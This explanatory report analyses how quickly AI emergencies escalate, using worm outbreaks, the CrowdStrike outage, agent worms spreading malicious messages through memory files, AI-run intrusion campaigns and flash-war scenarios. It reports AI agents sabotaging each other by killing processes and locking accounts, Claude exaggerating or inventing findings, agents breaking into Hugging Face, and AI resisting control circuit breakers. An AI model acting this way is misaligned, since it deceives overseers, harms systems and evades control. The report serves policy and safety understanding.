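# How Fast AI Emergencies Unfold: Minutes, Days or Months

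## What "fast" means: onset, escalation and irreversibility

An AI emergency is an event in which the misuse, malfunction, theft or unexpected behaviour of an AI system threatens large-scale harm and calls for an urgent response. Attackers might use a model to break into power grids in several countries, or a thief might copy a powerful model and pass it on. Governments have started to plan for such events. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, reports that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and that the Chinese foreign ministry announced an AI dialogue between the Chinese and U.S. governments after President Trump's summit visit to Beijing. How much such a dialogue could achieve during an emergency depends on how much time there is to respond, and opinions on that range from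 minutes to months.

The terms "AI agent" and "model weights" come up in nearly every scenario. An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, describes today's agents as able to complete complex tasks that would take people hours, days or even weeks. An agent doesn't need to wait for a person between steps, so its mistakes can pile up at the speed of a computer. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, even without the developer's consent.

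One argument for crisis preparedness is that an AI malfunction or coordinated misuse could spread through connected networks in minutes, before any government could confer with another, whereas an industrial accident unfolds over hours or days. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which examines rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, gives a more technical version. It warns of a "temporal mismatch" between the spread of malicious content and coordination across borders, which takes hours to days. Malicious content can spread through networks of AI agents in logarithmic time, so a network a thousand times larger takes only a few more steps to fill.

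Other people expect most dangerous AI events to build over days or months. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control, in which minor disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Its worked example is an economy in which AI displaces human labour and people lose their autonomy. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also contrasts a quick, overt takeover with threats and vulnerabilities that accumulate until they reach a trigger point. But a plausible mechanism doesn't show how often it operates, so the claim that *most* dangerous events are slow needs records to support it, as does the claim that they unfold in minutes.

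Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Karson and Koh, who work on international strategy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), define an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response". They exclude slow-onset problems such as model drift, the gradual loss of a model's accuracy as the world moves away from its training data, because these need sustained repair and an emergency call wouldn't help. That is a sensible boundary for a hotline, but events collected under this definition can't show how often AI incidents are urgent, because it excludes any that aren't. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines incidents more broadly. According to a summary by the trade association techUK, *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, an incident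 can be "an event, circumstance or series of events", and the effects of an AI disaster can be immediate and localised or widespread and lasting.

Both camps can also be right about the same event. In the accumulation story, the weakening takes years but the final collapse might take an afternoon, so whether the event counts as fast depends on when the observer starts measuring.

### Several clocks in one event

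When two accidents both start suddenly and grow slowly, the difference that matters to the person responding is how soon somebody notices. Suppose a pipe cracks behind a bathroom wall and drips for months. The owner learns of it when a stain appears on the ceiling below, by which time the joist has rotted. Now suppose lightning sets a patch of peat alight and the fire creeps underground at a few metres a week. Walkers smell smoke the same afternoon, so the fire service has a month to dig a trench around it.

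AI emergencies need the same separation. The word "fast" can refer to any of these:

- Onset: the time from the triggering act or fault to the first harmful effect.
- Escalation: the growth of the harm, or its spread, after onset.
- Detection: the time until somebody notices the event and recognises it for what it is.
- Notification delay: the time between the event, or its discovery, and the warning of an affected party or government.
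- Irreversibility: the time until the earlier state is beyond restoring at any acceptable cost.

Gomez and colleagues contrast two cyberattacks from before the age of AI agents that show how much these can differ. In the SolarWinds campaign, attackers hid in updates to widely used business software, and the tainted updates reached roughly 18,000 organisations. The campaign was slow by nearly any measure, but that didn't help defenders during the attackers' first fourteen months or so of access, because nobody had found them. NotPetya, a destructive program of 2017, struck almost simultaneously across shared infrastructure and did more than $10 billion of damage. Gomez and colleagues write that it left no window for detection.

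Different people can also detect an emergency at different times. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion piece in the Oman Observer, reports that in 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, before Hugging Face contained it. It also reports that OpenAI did not realise for several days that the agents were its own, so Hugging Face knew it had an intruder while the only company that could have switched the agents off did not know it was involved.

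Some harms have no onset, end or single incident to isolate. Gomez and colleagues call these ongoing, low-level harms across a large population "standing conditions". Their example is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An alarm triggered by the mere presence of such harm would never stop, so they propose watching for an abnormal change in its rate, severity or distribution, as banks do with fraud losses. That change has a date, so the clocks described above can start from it.

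### Doubling time

Escalation is the easiest of these to put into numbers, because many harms that spread do so by multiplication: each infected machine infects others, each copy of a file gives rise to more copies. The useful measure is the doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. If it stays constant, then

time = doubling time × log₂(final size ÷ starting size)

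The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor. Growth from one machine to a million takes about 20 doublings, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

| Doubling time | Thousandfold growth (10 doublings) | Millionfold growth (20 doublings) | Billionfold growth (30 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | under 2 minutes | about 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 20 hours | 30 hours |
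| 5 days | 50 days | 100 days | 150 days |

How long a catastrophe takes to unfold depends much more on its doubling time than on its size. Across a row, a billionfold increase takes only one and a half times as long as a millionfold one, while down a column, the total time increases in proportion to the doubling time. An argument over whether some AI event would take minutes or months is therefore mostly an argument about its doubling time, which can be estimated from existing records for several kinds of event.

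Harm that multiplies is also easy to underestimate early on. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, or 100 days if the harm doubles every five days. On day 50, the harm would be about a thousandth of its final size and would look quite manageable. The last doubling adds about as much harm as all the earlier ones together.

Growth slows as targets and resources run short. A program that spreads by attacking machines at random gains a new machine with almost every successful attempt at first. Once it holds half of the vulnerable machines, half of those attempts land on machines it already has, so its growth rate halves. Bandwidth, computing power and money also run short. Defenders patch, disconnect and delete, and the total shrinks once they remove cases faster than new ones arise. Projecting an early doubling time forward therefore usually gives the soonest that an event could reach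 a given size, though an attacker might shorten the doubling time by finding a better method or buying more computers.

The formula does not apply where harm does not multiply. Gomez and colleagues distinguish contagion, in which failure passes from one system to the next, from common exposure, in which many systems fail together because they depend on the same supplier. If a million companies use one AI model and an update breaks it, the starting size is already a million. There is no escalation to interrupt, so the harm can only be prevented before the update goes out.

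### The response window

The response window is the time between the detection of an event and its point of irreversibility. For a harm that multiplies, its length follows from the same arithmetic:

response window = doubling time × log₂(size at the point of irreversibility ÷ size at detection)

Suppose defenders notice an outbreak when it has reached a thousandth of the size at which it becomes unstoppable. They then have about ten doublings left, which is 100 seconds if the harm doubles every ten seconds, ten hours if it doubles every hour, and 50 days if it doubles every five days. If better monitoring let them notice the outbreak one doubling earlier, they would gain five days in the slowest case but only ten seconds in the fastest. No plausible improvement in monitoring would give a foreign ministry time to act in the fastest case.

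A diplomatic process here means any exchange between governments about an event, from a technical notification to a negotiated joint measure. **It can affect whether the event passes the point of irreversibility only if it produces a decision inside the response window, or if the governments agreed on the decision beforehand.** Talks held afterwards may still help with repair, compensation or keeping the peace. Notification, consultation, decision and implementation all use up the window, so a decision made inside it may still come too late. In the example above, two governments that need one day to pass on a warning and three more to agree would be far too late for the outbreak that doubles hourly, but would have six weeks to spare for the one that doubles every five days.

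Reaching agreement is slow, so governments that agree on a response beforehand save time in an emergency. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, studies how a crisis could bring about global coordination and devotes a chapter of recommendations to preparing for one. Preparation matters all the more because the remedies are dangerous. The drastic containment measures in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Classes 1 and 2, include restrictions on critical infrastructure that would do severe and perhaps catastrophic damage on top of whatever the AI had done. Officials who first face that choice during an emergency will reasonably hesitate. The paper suggests that, ideally, there would be a threshold of damage to society above which such measures become warranted. Governments that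 had settled on the threshold beforehand would not have to argue about it during the emergency.

### Four layers of irreversibility

So far, this report has treated the point of irreversibility as a single moment. Gomez and colleagues split it into four, because an incident can be irreversible in one respect and still recoverable in another.

| Layer | Question | When an assessment becomes possible |
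|---|---|---|
| Process containment | Can anyone halt the process that produces the harm? | Within hours |
| Control restoration | Can the responsible party again direct, modify or shut down the system? | Days to weeks |
| Technical state | Can engineers recover the earlier weights, data and system behaviour? | Weeks to months |
| Structural and societal state | Can society recover its earlier trust, markets and institutions? | Possibly not for years |

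Their case of poisoned training data illustrates the layers. Since at least late 2024, a network of websites known as Pravda, which they link to Russian military intelligence, has published about 3.6 million false articles a year. AI developers' systems then absorb these articles as training data. Developers can block particular sites, but new ones appear, so containment only partly succeeds. Nobody can fully restore control, because nobody controls the training of all the affected models. Recovering the technical state would require many companies to retrain their models together, which is possible in principle but too expensive in practice. The public's trust in what chatbots tell them also continues to erode, and there is no obvious way to restore it.

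For each layer, Gomez and colleagues define a number *D* between 0 and 1, the fraction of the change that nobody can undo. In the same incident, *D* may be close to 0 for containment and exactly 1 for control, if the system has stopped doing harm but its owner will never command it again. Since the true value is rarely known on the first day, they propose that officials act on the worst value consistent with the first reports and revise it later. The reasoning goes back to the economists Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that when an action may do permanent damage and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the option to decide differently later has a value of its own. If officials downgrade an incident too early, they may permanently lose some of their possible responses.

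Gomez and colleagues treat each layer as a precondition for the next. If control is permanently lost, they score the technical and societal layers as wholly irreversible too. That seems too strong when a model's weights are stolen. The developer will never control the thief's copy, but its own copy runs as before, and whether society suffers lasting damage depends on what the thief does next.

The last column of the table gives the time people need to judge whether a layer is recoverable, so its entries are not deadlines. The layer may become unrecoverable long before then, and the response window ends when it does. For example, control over a set of weights can end the moment a download finishes, while investigators need weeks to establish that the download happened.

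Governments can still negotiate over the later layers. Where full restoration costs too much, Gomez and colleagues borrow an idea from the clean-up of polluted land, where regulators accept some remaining contamination depending on the site's use. A country might decide that its AI systems work well enough despite some poisoned data, but neighbours that depend on those systems and cannot inspect them might disagree. Talks about how much remaining damage to accept could take months without coming too late.

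## What can escalate within minutes

Anyone who receives an alarm has to read it, work out what it means and find somebody with the authority to act. That takes several minutes at best, and a computer can make thousands of attacks or trades in the meantime. In the flash crash of May 2010, for example, automated trading helped send US share prices into a plunge and most of the way back within about half an hour. The strongest case for an AI emergency that escalates in minutes rests on this gap in speed, and it needs three conditions:

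- No human step in the loop. If somebody has to open an attachment or approve an order at each stage, the event can go no faster than people do.
- Many identical targets. An attack or fault that works on one machine then works on all of them, and nobody has to spend time adapting it.
- Access or capacity already in place. Either the attacker has a route to the targets and enough bandwidth or computing power to use it, or the faulty system is already running on the machines it will harm.

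### SQL Slammer, 2003

The best-measured example is SQL Slammer, also called Sapphire, a computer worm that involved no AI. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine across a network. Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed its growth from monitors that logged its attempts to reach new machines. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the Internet, at least 75,000 of them.

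These figures fit the doubling formula well. Growth from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or under two and a half minutes at 8.5 seconds each, and the worm reached its full scanning rate after about three minutes. Its spread slowed for the rest of the ten minutes because it kept hitting machines that were already infected and networks were clogged.

Slammer spread quickly because the whole worm fit into a single 404-byte packet, which an infected machine could send without waiting for replies. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, so the number of machines it infected took about 37 minutes to double. Slammer picked addresses at random, and each infected machine sent an average of 4,000 packets a second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, about one packet in 57,000 would find a victim, so each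 infected machine would find one about every 14 seconds. The measured rate was somewhat faster, which would make sense if 75,000 is an undercount. The number of identical targets matters because with half as many vulnerable machines, each copy would need twice as long to find one.

Many network operators blocked the worm's traffic within an hour. Luckily, it used a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that few essential services needed. But Moore and colleagues found that the blocking did not limit the spread, because almost every susceptible machine was already infected. Their later article, *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), describes how emergency-call terminals in Bellevue, Washington, and part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed. The useful time to act was before the outbreak, since Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, in July 2002.

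Slammer had to search for vulnerable machines, and a worm that started with a list of them could spread much faster. *The math behind Flash Worms* cites a 2004 simulation by Staniford, Moore and colleagues in which a Slammer-type worm with such a list reached 95% of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds. The same researchers had earlier guessed 30 seconds. Nobody has seen this happen on the real Internet. The attacker would also need time to compile the list, and somebody might notice the probing.

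### The CrowdStrike outage, 2024

A fault can escalate just as quickly without spreading from machine to machine. CrowdStrike, a security company, runs protective software on its customers' computers and sends it frequent updates about new methods of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released an update that supplied 21 inputs where the software expected 20, and Windows machines that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines, according to a Microsoft count reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024).

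Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that had already crashed. Technicians at first repaired these by hand, and CrowdStrike introduced automated repair only on 22 July. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, almost eleven days after the release. Both percentages include machines that never crashed, so they overstate the share of crashed machines that had recovered.

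CrowdStrike released its full software updates slowly, trying them on its own computers first and then on early adopters, and customers could stay a version or two behind. Its rapid updates skipped those stages so that they could counter new attacks quickly. Moore and colleagues had concluded from Slammer that defences against fast worms must be automatic, since no administrator could react in time. **But an automatic defence with access to millions of similar machines meets all three conditions itself, so a mistake in it can do damage as fast as an attack.** CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for its rapid updates too, which somewhat slows its response to attackers but gives it a chance to catch its own errors.

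### AI-driven worms

Slammer and the CrowdStrike update each affected only one kind of software. An AI model could get around this limit by devising a different attack for each machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that does this. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 varied machines, the worm took about five days to reach half of them, or roughly one new machine every seven hours. Its spread was nearly linear at first and then slowed because the remaining machines were harder to break into, so it never had a steady doubling time.

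The worm was slow because each target required hundreds of calls to a language model to survey the machine, plan an attack and write the code, whereas Slammer needed one packet per target.

The test favored the worm in some ways. Every machine had at least one weakness, none ran antivirus software, and the worm could reach all of them directly. It also used AI chips that the researchers supplied, whereas a real worm might have had to wait for stolen hardware. But it ran on a small, freely available model from 2025, and more than half of its attempts to take over a machine failed, mostly because of badly formed code. Guan and colleagues expect the five days to shrink as models and chips improve. To cover half of the same network in ten minutes, the worm would have to become about 720 times faster. It may eventually do so, but for now defenders have days to respond to this kind of worm.

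AI could also contribute to an outbreak lasting minutes if its slow work is done before the worm is released. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines whether AI could help people develop "elite exploits", its term for attacks on widely used software that spread without any action by the user. A worm carrying one would not need an AI model as it spread, and could repeat a fixed attack at the speed of the network. It might take weeks or months to prepare and then escalate in ten minutes. This is the most convincing case for an AI emergency that unfolds in minutes, because it meets all three conditions and every part except the AI's contribution has a precedent.

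Defenders may also get less warning. Slammer's victims had six months to install the patch, but Guan and colleagues think a worm like theirs could exploit a newly published flaw within hours.

### Cascades among AI agents

Attacks can also spread through AI agents, because they read and act on text. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) tested three software frameworks for building agents. In the attack it describes, an agent saves a malicious message to one of its own files, rereads it when it next wakes to check for work, and posts a version of it where other agents will see it. No person has to click on anything, so the speed depends on how often the agents wake. If they wake frequently, the attack could compromise every agent within reach in minutes.

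*AgentWorm* (2026) projects how a similar attack would spread. If each agent contacts five others in every cycle of interaction and 84% of the attempts succeed, as they did with the most compliant model, nearly all agents are infected after seven or eight cycles. Eight cycles take eight minutes if agents exchange messages every minute, and eight days if they do so once a day. Even if operators clear half of all infected agents in every cycle, between 37% and 58% of agents remain infected in the long run. These projections assume a uniform network, and nobody has measured an outbreak of this kind.

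Ordinary mistakes can spread the same way. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an outdated notice about a move to a new data source in one agent's instructions and counted how many other agents on the team came to rely on it. In one framework where a central agent assigned the work, most of the team had adopted the error by the second message step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment by Barrak in which agents further down a chain corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. The harm stays inside the team unless the team's output controls something outside it, such as payments or a power supply.

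Agents can also fail together without communicating. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which copies of one model, given similar instructions, kept making the same choices. In one, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their branch of a shared programming project. In another, agents competing for places in a job queue sent automatic requests as often as 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misbehaviour might also correlate across copies. If so, a million copies of a model could make the same bad choice, and the condition of many identical targets could apply to behaviour as well as software.

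In the same Anthropic research, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, without being told about the others. All the models tested soon took the resulting interference for deliberate sabotage and retaliated by shutting down each other's processes and locking each other's accounts. Each run lasted four hours. Most runs with the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The fighting began quickly, but a person would often have had time to step in before it ended.

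*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends circuit breakers for cascades that people could not interrupt. These are automatic cut-offs that operators install in advance, like trading halts on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. They suit accidents because an accidental cascade stops once the systems are disconnected. An AI that was deliberately resisting control would look for a way around them, so the paper proposes a graduated series of deliberate measures for that case.

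### Could automated forces start a war?

The gravest claim about speed is that automated military systems could start a war before people intervene. United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, a 2026 article by Tshilidzi Marwala, argues that AI has cut some military decisions from hours to seconds or less, and describes how two such systems could provoke each other:

1. One country's AI estimates a 70% chance that a rival will attack.
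2. On the strength of that estimate, it moves its own side to a defensive stance.
3. The rival's AI detects the change and interprets it as a sign of an imminent attack, which seems to confirm its own forecast.
4. The rival escalates, and the first country now has evidence that its original estimate was right.

The systems could escalate a conflict even if neither government intended to attack. Each responds to what it predicts the other will do, so a small error in the data could be enough to start the loop. Marwala warns that such a "flash war" could unfold faster than a diplomat can pick up a phone. To slow escalation, he proposes limiting how far models can retrain without human oversight and requiring a person's approval for action in the most dangerous settings.

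The loop runs in minutes only if software can carry out the second and fourth steps as well as recommend them. Ships and troops take hours or days to move, however quickly a model orders it, but cyberattacks, jamming and missile defences can be activated almost at once. Marwala gives no recorded case of such a loop. Anthropic's three quarrelling agents are perhaps the closest to an experiment, since they too mistook innocent actions for hostile ones. But those agents could leave each other messages, and many of them stopped fighting that way. The systems of opposing armies might have no way to communicate.

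AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) replies that leaders will not hand the gravest decisions to AI. US law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. Governments could break these promises, so the commentary puts more weight on politics. Elected leaders would face an outcry if they delegated nuclear decisions, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. Armed forces also have little use for AI in these decisions, because nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decision-making.

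On this view, speed is dangerous mainly because it leaves people less time to exercise judgment. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a report of incoming missiles and decide on a response. Hypersonic weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, come much closer before anybody detects them and could cut that time to less than ten minutes. People under such pressure tend to seize on the first idea they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, US officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and had time to drop them.

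This answer works well for nuclear launch but less well for conventional fighting. AI Frontiers itself reports that both sides in the 2026 US-Iran war used AI to find and strike moving targets, in a cycle that one military analysis called a "90-second war" repeated over months. It also predicts that miscalculation will be almost certain when opposing military AI systems first meet directly. Automated forces could then kill people before any leader heard of the clash.

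Governments would still have to make decisions before a clash became a war, and AI may not speed those decisions up. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) took a group of experts through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When offered an AI adviser, the experts wanted to know how it had reached its recommendations before trusting them, which took time. They would probably have been reluctant to let it make the final decision.

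In one version of Chivvis and Kavanagh's scenario, China had deliberately taken people out of its decision loop to prove that it would not back down, so a government might have a motive to delegate decisions to machines. The experts then found it hard to tell whether a person or a machine had made a given move. Chivvis and Kavanagh also cite an experiment by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an AI-enabled weapon had killed Americans by accident than when only a human operator was involved. A machine's mistake may therefore be harder to forgive. The evidence makes a skirmish within minutes plausible, but a war within minutes would require governments to have delegated far more to machines than they are known to have.

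### Fast escalation and irreversible harm

An event can escalate in minutes and still leave weeks to repair the damage. Slammer and CrowdStrike's update both escalated that quickly, but neither case shows that the main damage was permanent. Slammer carried no destructive code and did its damage by overloading networks and knocking out database servers. The machines that CrowdStrike's update crashed eventually worked again, though customers will not recover the lost working days.

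A worm could also spread within minutes and do its damage later. Moore and colleagues point out that if Slammer had stopped scanning after ten minutes, investigators might have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and the worm could have stayed on more than 75,000 machines for later use. Escalation would have ended before anybody noticed, but most of the harm would still have been to come, so defenders would have had time to respond if they found the infected machines soon enough.

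Harm can become irreversible within minutes only if its cause does damage on arrival. A worm that wipes data does this when the victim has no backup out of its reach, and NotPetya, the destructive program of 2017, is probably the closest recorded case. This is why GovAI's threat model concerns data-damaging worms. Whether the loss is permanent still depends on preparation, because a company with offline copies can rebuild in days what a company without them has lost for good.

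A nuclear strike is the clearest case of an emergency that can escalate within minutes, and no backup helps. It is this fast because the missile's flight time is short, as it was long before anyone added AI.

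## How fast intrusion campaigns run by AI agents move

A worm infects any vulnerable machine it reaches. Spies and extortionists usually want something from a particular victim, such as a ministry's email or a company's customer records, and have to find a way to it. One such break-in is an intrusion, and a series of them by the same attackers is a campaign. An intrusion has four stages:

- Preparation: the attackers choose a victim, study it and gather what they need to get in.
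- Entry: they take over a first account or machine.
- Movement: they work their way from there to the systems that matter.
- Theft or damage: they copy data out, or lock or destroy it.

AI agents can now do much of the work in all four stages, but that doesn't make every stage faster. Skilled criminals were already very quick at some stages, and in others the attackers have to wait for somebody to make a mistake.

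### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using its model Claude to break into organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers tried to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded with a handful. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets and after that mainly approved each next stage.

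According to Anthropic, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness, use it to get in and take a first look around, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. Extracting a database and sorting its contents by intelligence value took Claude another two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. Together, these two stages took three to ten hours of machine work per victim but at most half an hour of a person's time. At half an hour each, one operator could supervise sixteen such intrusions in an eight-hour day. Claude worked on several targets in parallel, so the attackers' main gain was probably that a small team could run more break-ins at once.

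The operators lost some of that gain because Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally made them up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic then took ten days to work out how far the campaign extended. Meanwhile, it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public in November 2025, about two months after it first noticed the activity. Ten days is at least 24 times as long as the machine work on one victim, so an investigation at that pace could protect later targets but would usually be too late for the current one.

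### Preparation

Some preparation still takes months. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported the same month, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of a Binance AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that this tool was the only novelty and that the other steps needed no AI. An AI model could write the messages for a hundred sham interviews at once, but each candidate would still take days to reply and longer to trust the interviewer.

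AI helps more with finding flaws in software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators whose agents searched for unknown flaws around the clock, even while the operators were away. One automated search, aimed at network devices, produced more than a dozen possible discoveries in a month. Anthropic doesn't estimate how long people would have taken, but it says that shortages of working attack code and of people skilled enough to use it previously limited the scale of such operations.

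Once a flaw and the code to exploit it are public, attackers hurry to use them before victims install the fix. CrowdStrike's August Threat Hunting Report (2026) found that, among attacks in the first half of the year on flaws with published, working attack code, 88% came within 48 hours of the code's release. In April, a group linked to Belarus was active just over 20 hours after a flaw became public. CrowdStrike notes that attackers were getting quicker before the most capable AI models appeared, and expects those models to shorten the time further.

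The 88% is a share of attacks, not the share of new flaws that attackers use within two days. A single flaw that drew many attacks on its first day could account for much of it.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, which means that attacks on the flaws in its data began, on average, a week before the patch came out. The data come from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, where Kutscher heads the consulting business. A few flaws that spies had used secretly for months could lower the average considerably, so it is a poor guide to the typical flaw. But when an attack comes before the patch, even installing every update within an hour of its release can't prevent it.

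Defenders also use AI to find flaws, but repairs lag behind discoveries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes the security company VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

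That backlog may look worse than it is, because some of the reports may have been only days old, and a flaw known only to its finder and the maintainer does no harm yet. But an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaw, and a slower repair leaves more time for that. Once the maintainer has written a fix, users still have to install it.

Projects with more staff patch many more flaws. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks on such flaws.

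### From entry to theft

The security industry usually measures an intrusion's speed by breakout time, the interval between an attacker's first access to a network and the first move to another machine inside it. CrowdStrike's Global Threat Report (February 2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The average was 98 minutes in 2021 and 48 in 2024, according to Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report* (2026). It roughly halved over those three years, then fell in 2025 at a rate that would halve it again in about sixteen months.

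Most of the drop since 2021 came before attackers had capable AI agents. CrowdStrike associates the recent fall with AI, which may well be partly right. But Mandiant's investigators don't regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Kutscher says the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic failures by people and organisations.

Many criminal groups specialise, so that one breaks into a network and passes its access to another, which may then demand a ransom. Mandiant reports that the median time between the first access and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the original break-in, not because groups became 1,300 times faster at breaking in. They now prepare before the break-in for work they used to do afterwards.

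CrowdStrike, Mandiant and Kiteworks all sell defences, so they benefit from frightening statistics. The first two also see mainly their own customers' incidents. Comparisons between years need care too, because CrowdStrike's August report counts automated attacks, which earlier editions left out, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). Even with these included, the number of intrusions rose by only about 4%, against 27% the year before. CrowdStrike's explanation was that attackers were spending their time on fewer, more complex campaigns. Mandiant's caution about the role of AI is easier to trust, because a company that sells protection against AI-driven attacks has little to gain from playing them down.

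AI agents haven't clearly been faster than the fastest human criminals at a single break-in. In one case in Anthropic's September report, extortionists linked to a collective called ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. CrowdStrike describes a different group that tricked people over the phone and, in one case, began stealing data less than five minutes after taking over an account. The two times aren't directly comparable, because the second group may have needed only what the account could already access.

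| Stage | Mostly human attackers | AI agents with some supervision | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Months for the Binance theft | More than a dozen possible new flaws in a month | Faster research, but winning a victim's trust takes as long as before |
| Entry | One successful phone call can be enough | 1–4 hours, including the search for a weakness | Much less labour, no clear gain over the fastest people |
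| Movement | 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine | About 3 hours to control a victim's cloud systems | Less skill needed, speeds hard to compare |
| Theft or damage | Theft can begin within 4 minutes of entry | 2–6 hours to extract and sort a database | Much quicker sorting of what the attackers stole |

The last row matters for espionage because stolen files are of little use until somebody reads them. In the ShinyHunters cases, an affiliate's agents also attacked a software provider and took about 34 hours to copy login tokens belonging to more than 40 of its corporate customers, doing nearly all of the work themselves.

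Defenders lose far more time by failing to notice an intruder than attackers could save by moving faster. According to Kutscher, the median intruder in 2025 was in the network for 14 days before anybody noticed, up from 11 the year before. That is about 700 times the average breakout time of 29 minutes. If AI cut breakout to one minute, the typical victim would hardly be worse off, because it would still take days to notice the intruder. The change would matter a great deal to the best-defended organisations, which might otherwise catch an intruder on the first machine.

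Spies often prefer to move slowly. The median espionage intrusion went undetected for 122 days, and one hidden program on network devices typically lasted nearly 400. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they may have no record of how it got in.

### How far models get in simulated networks

Records of real attacks lag behind the technology. The September cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its stronger Fable or Mythos models. Tests give a better idea of what the newest models could do, though test environments are easier than real ones.

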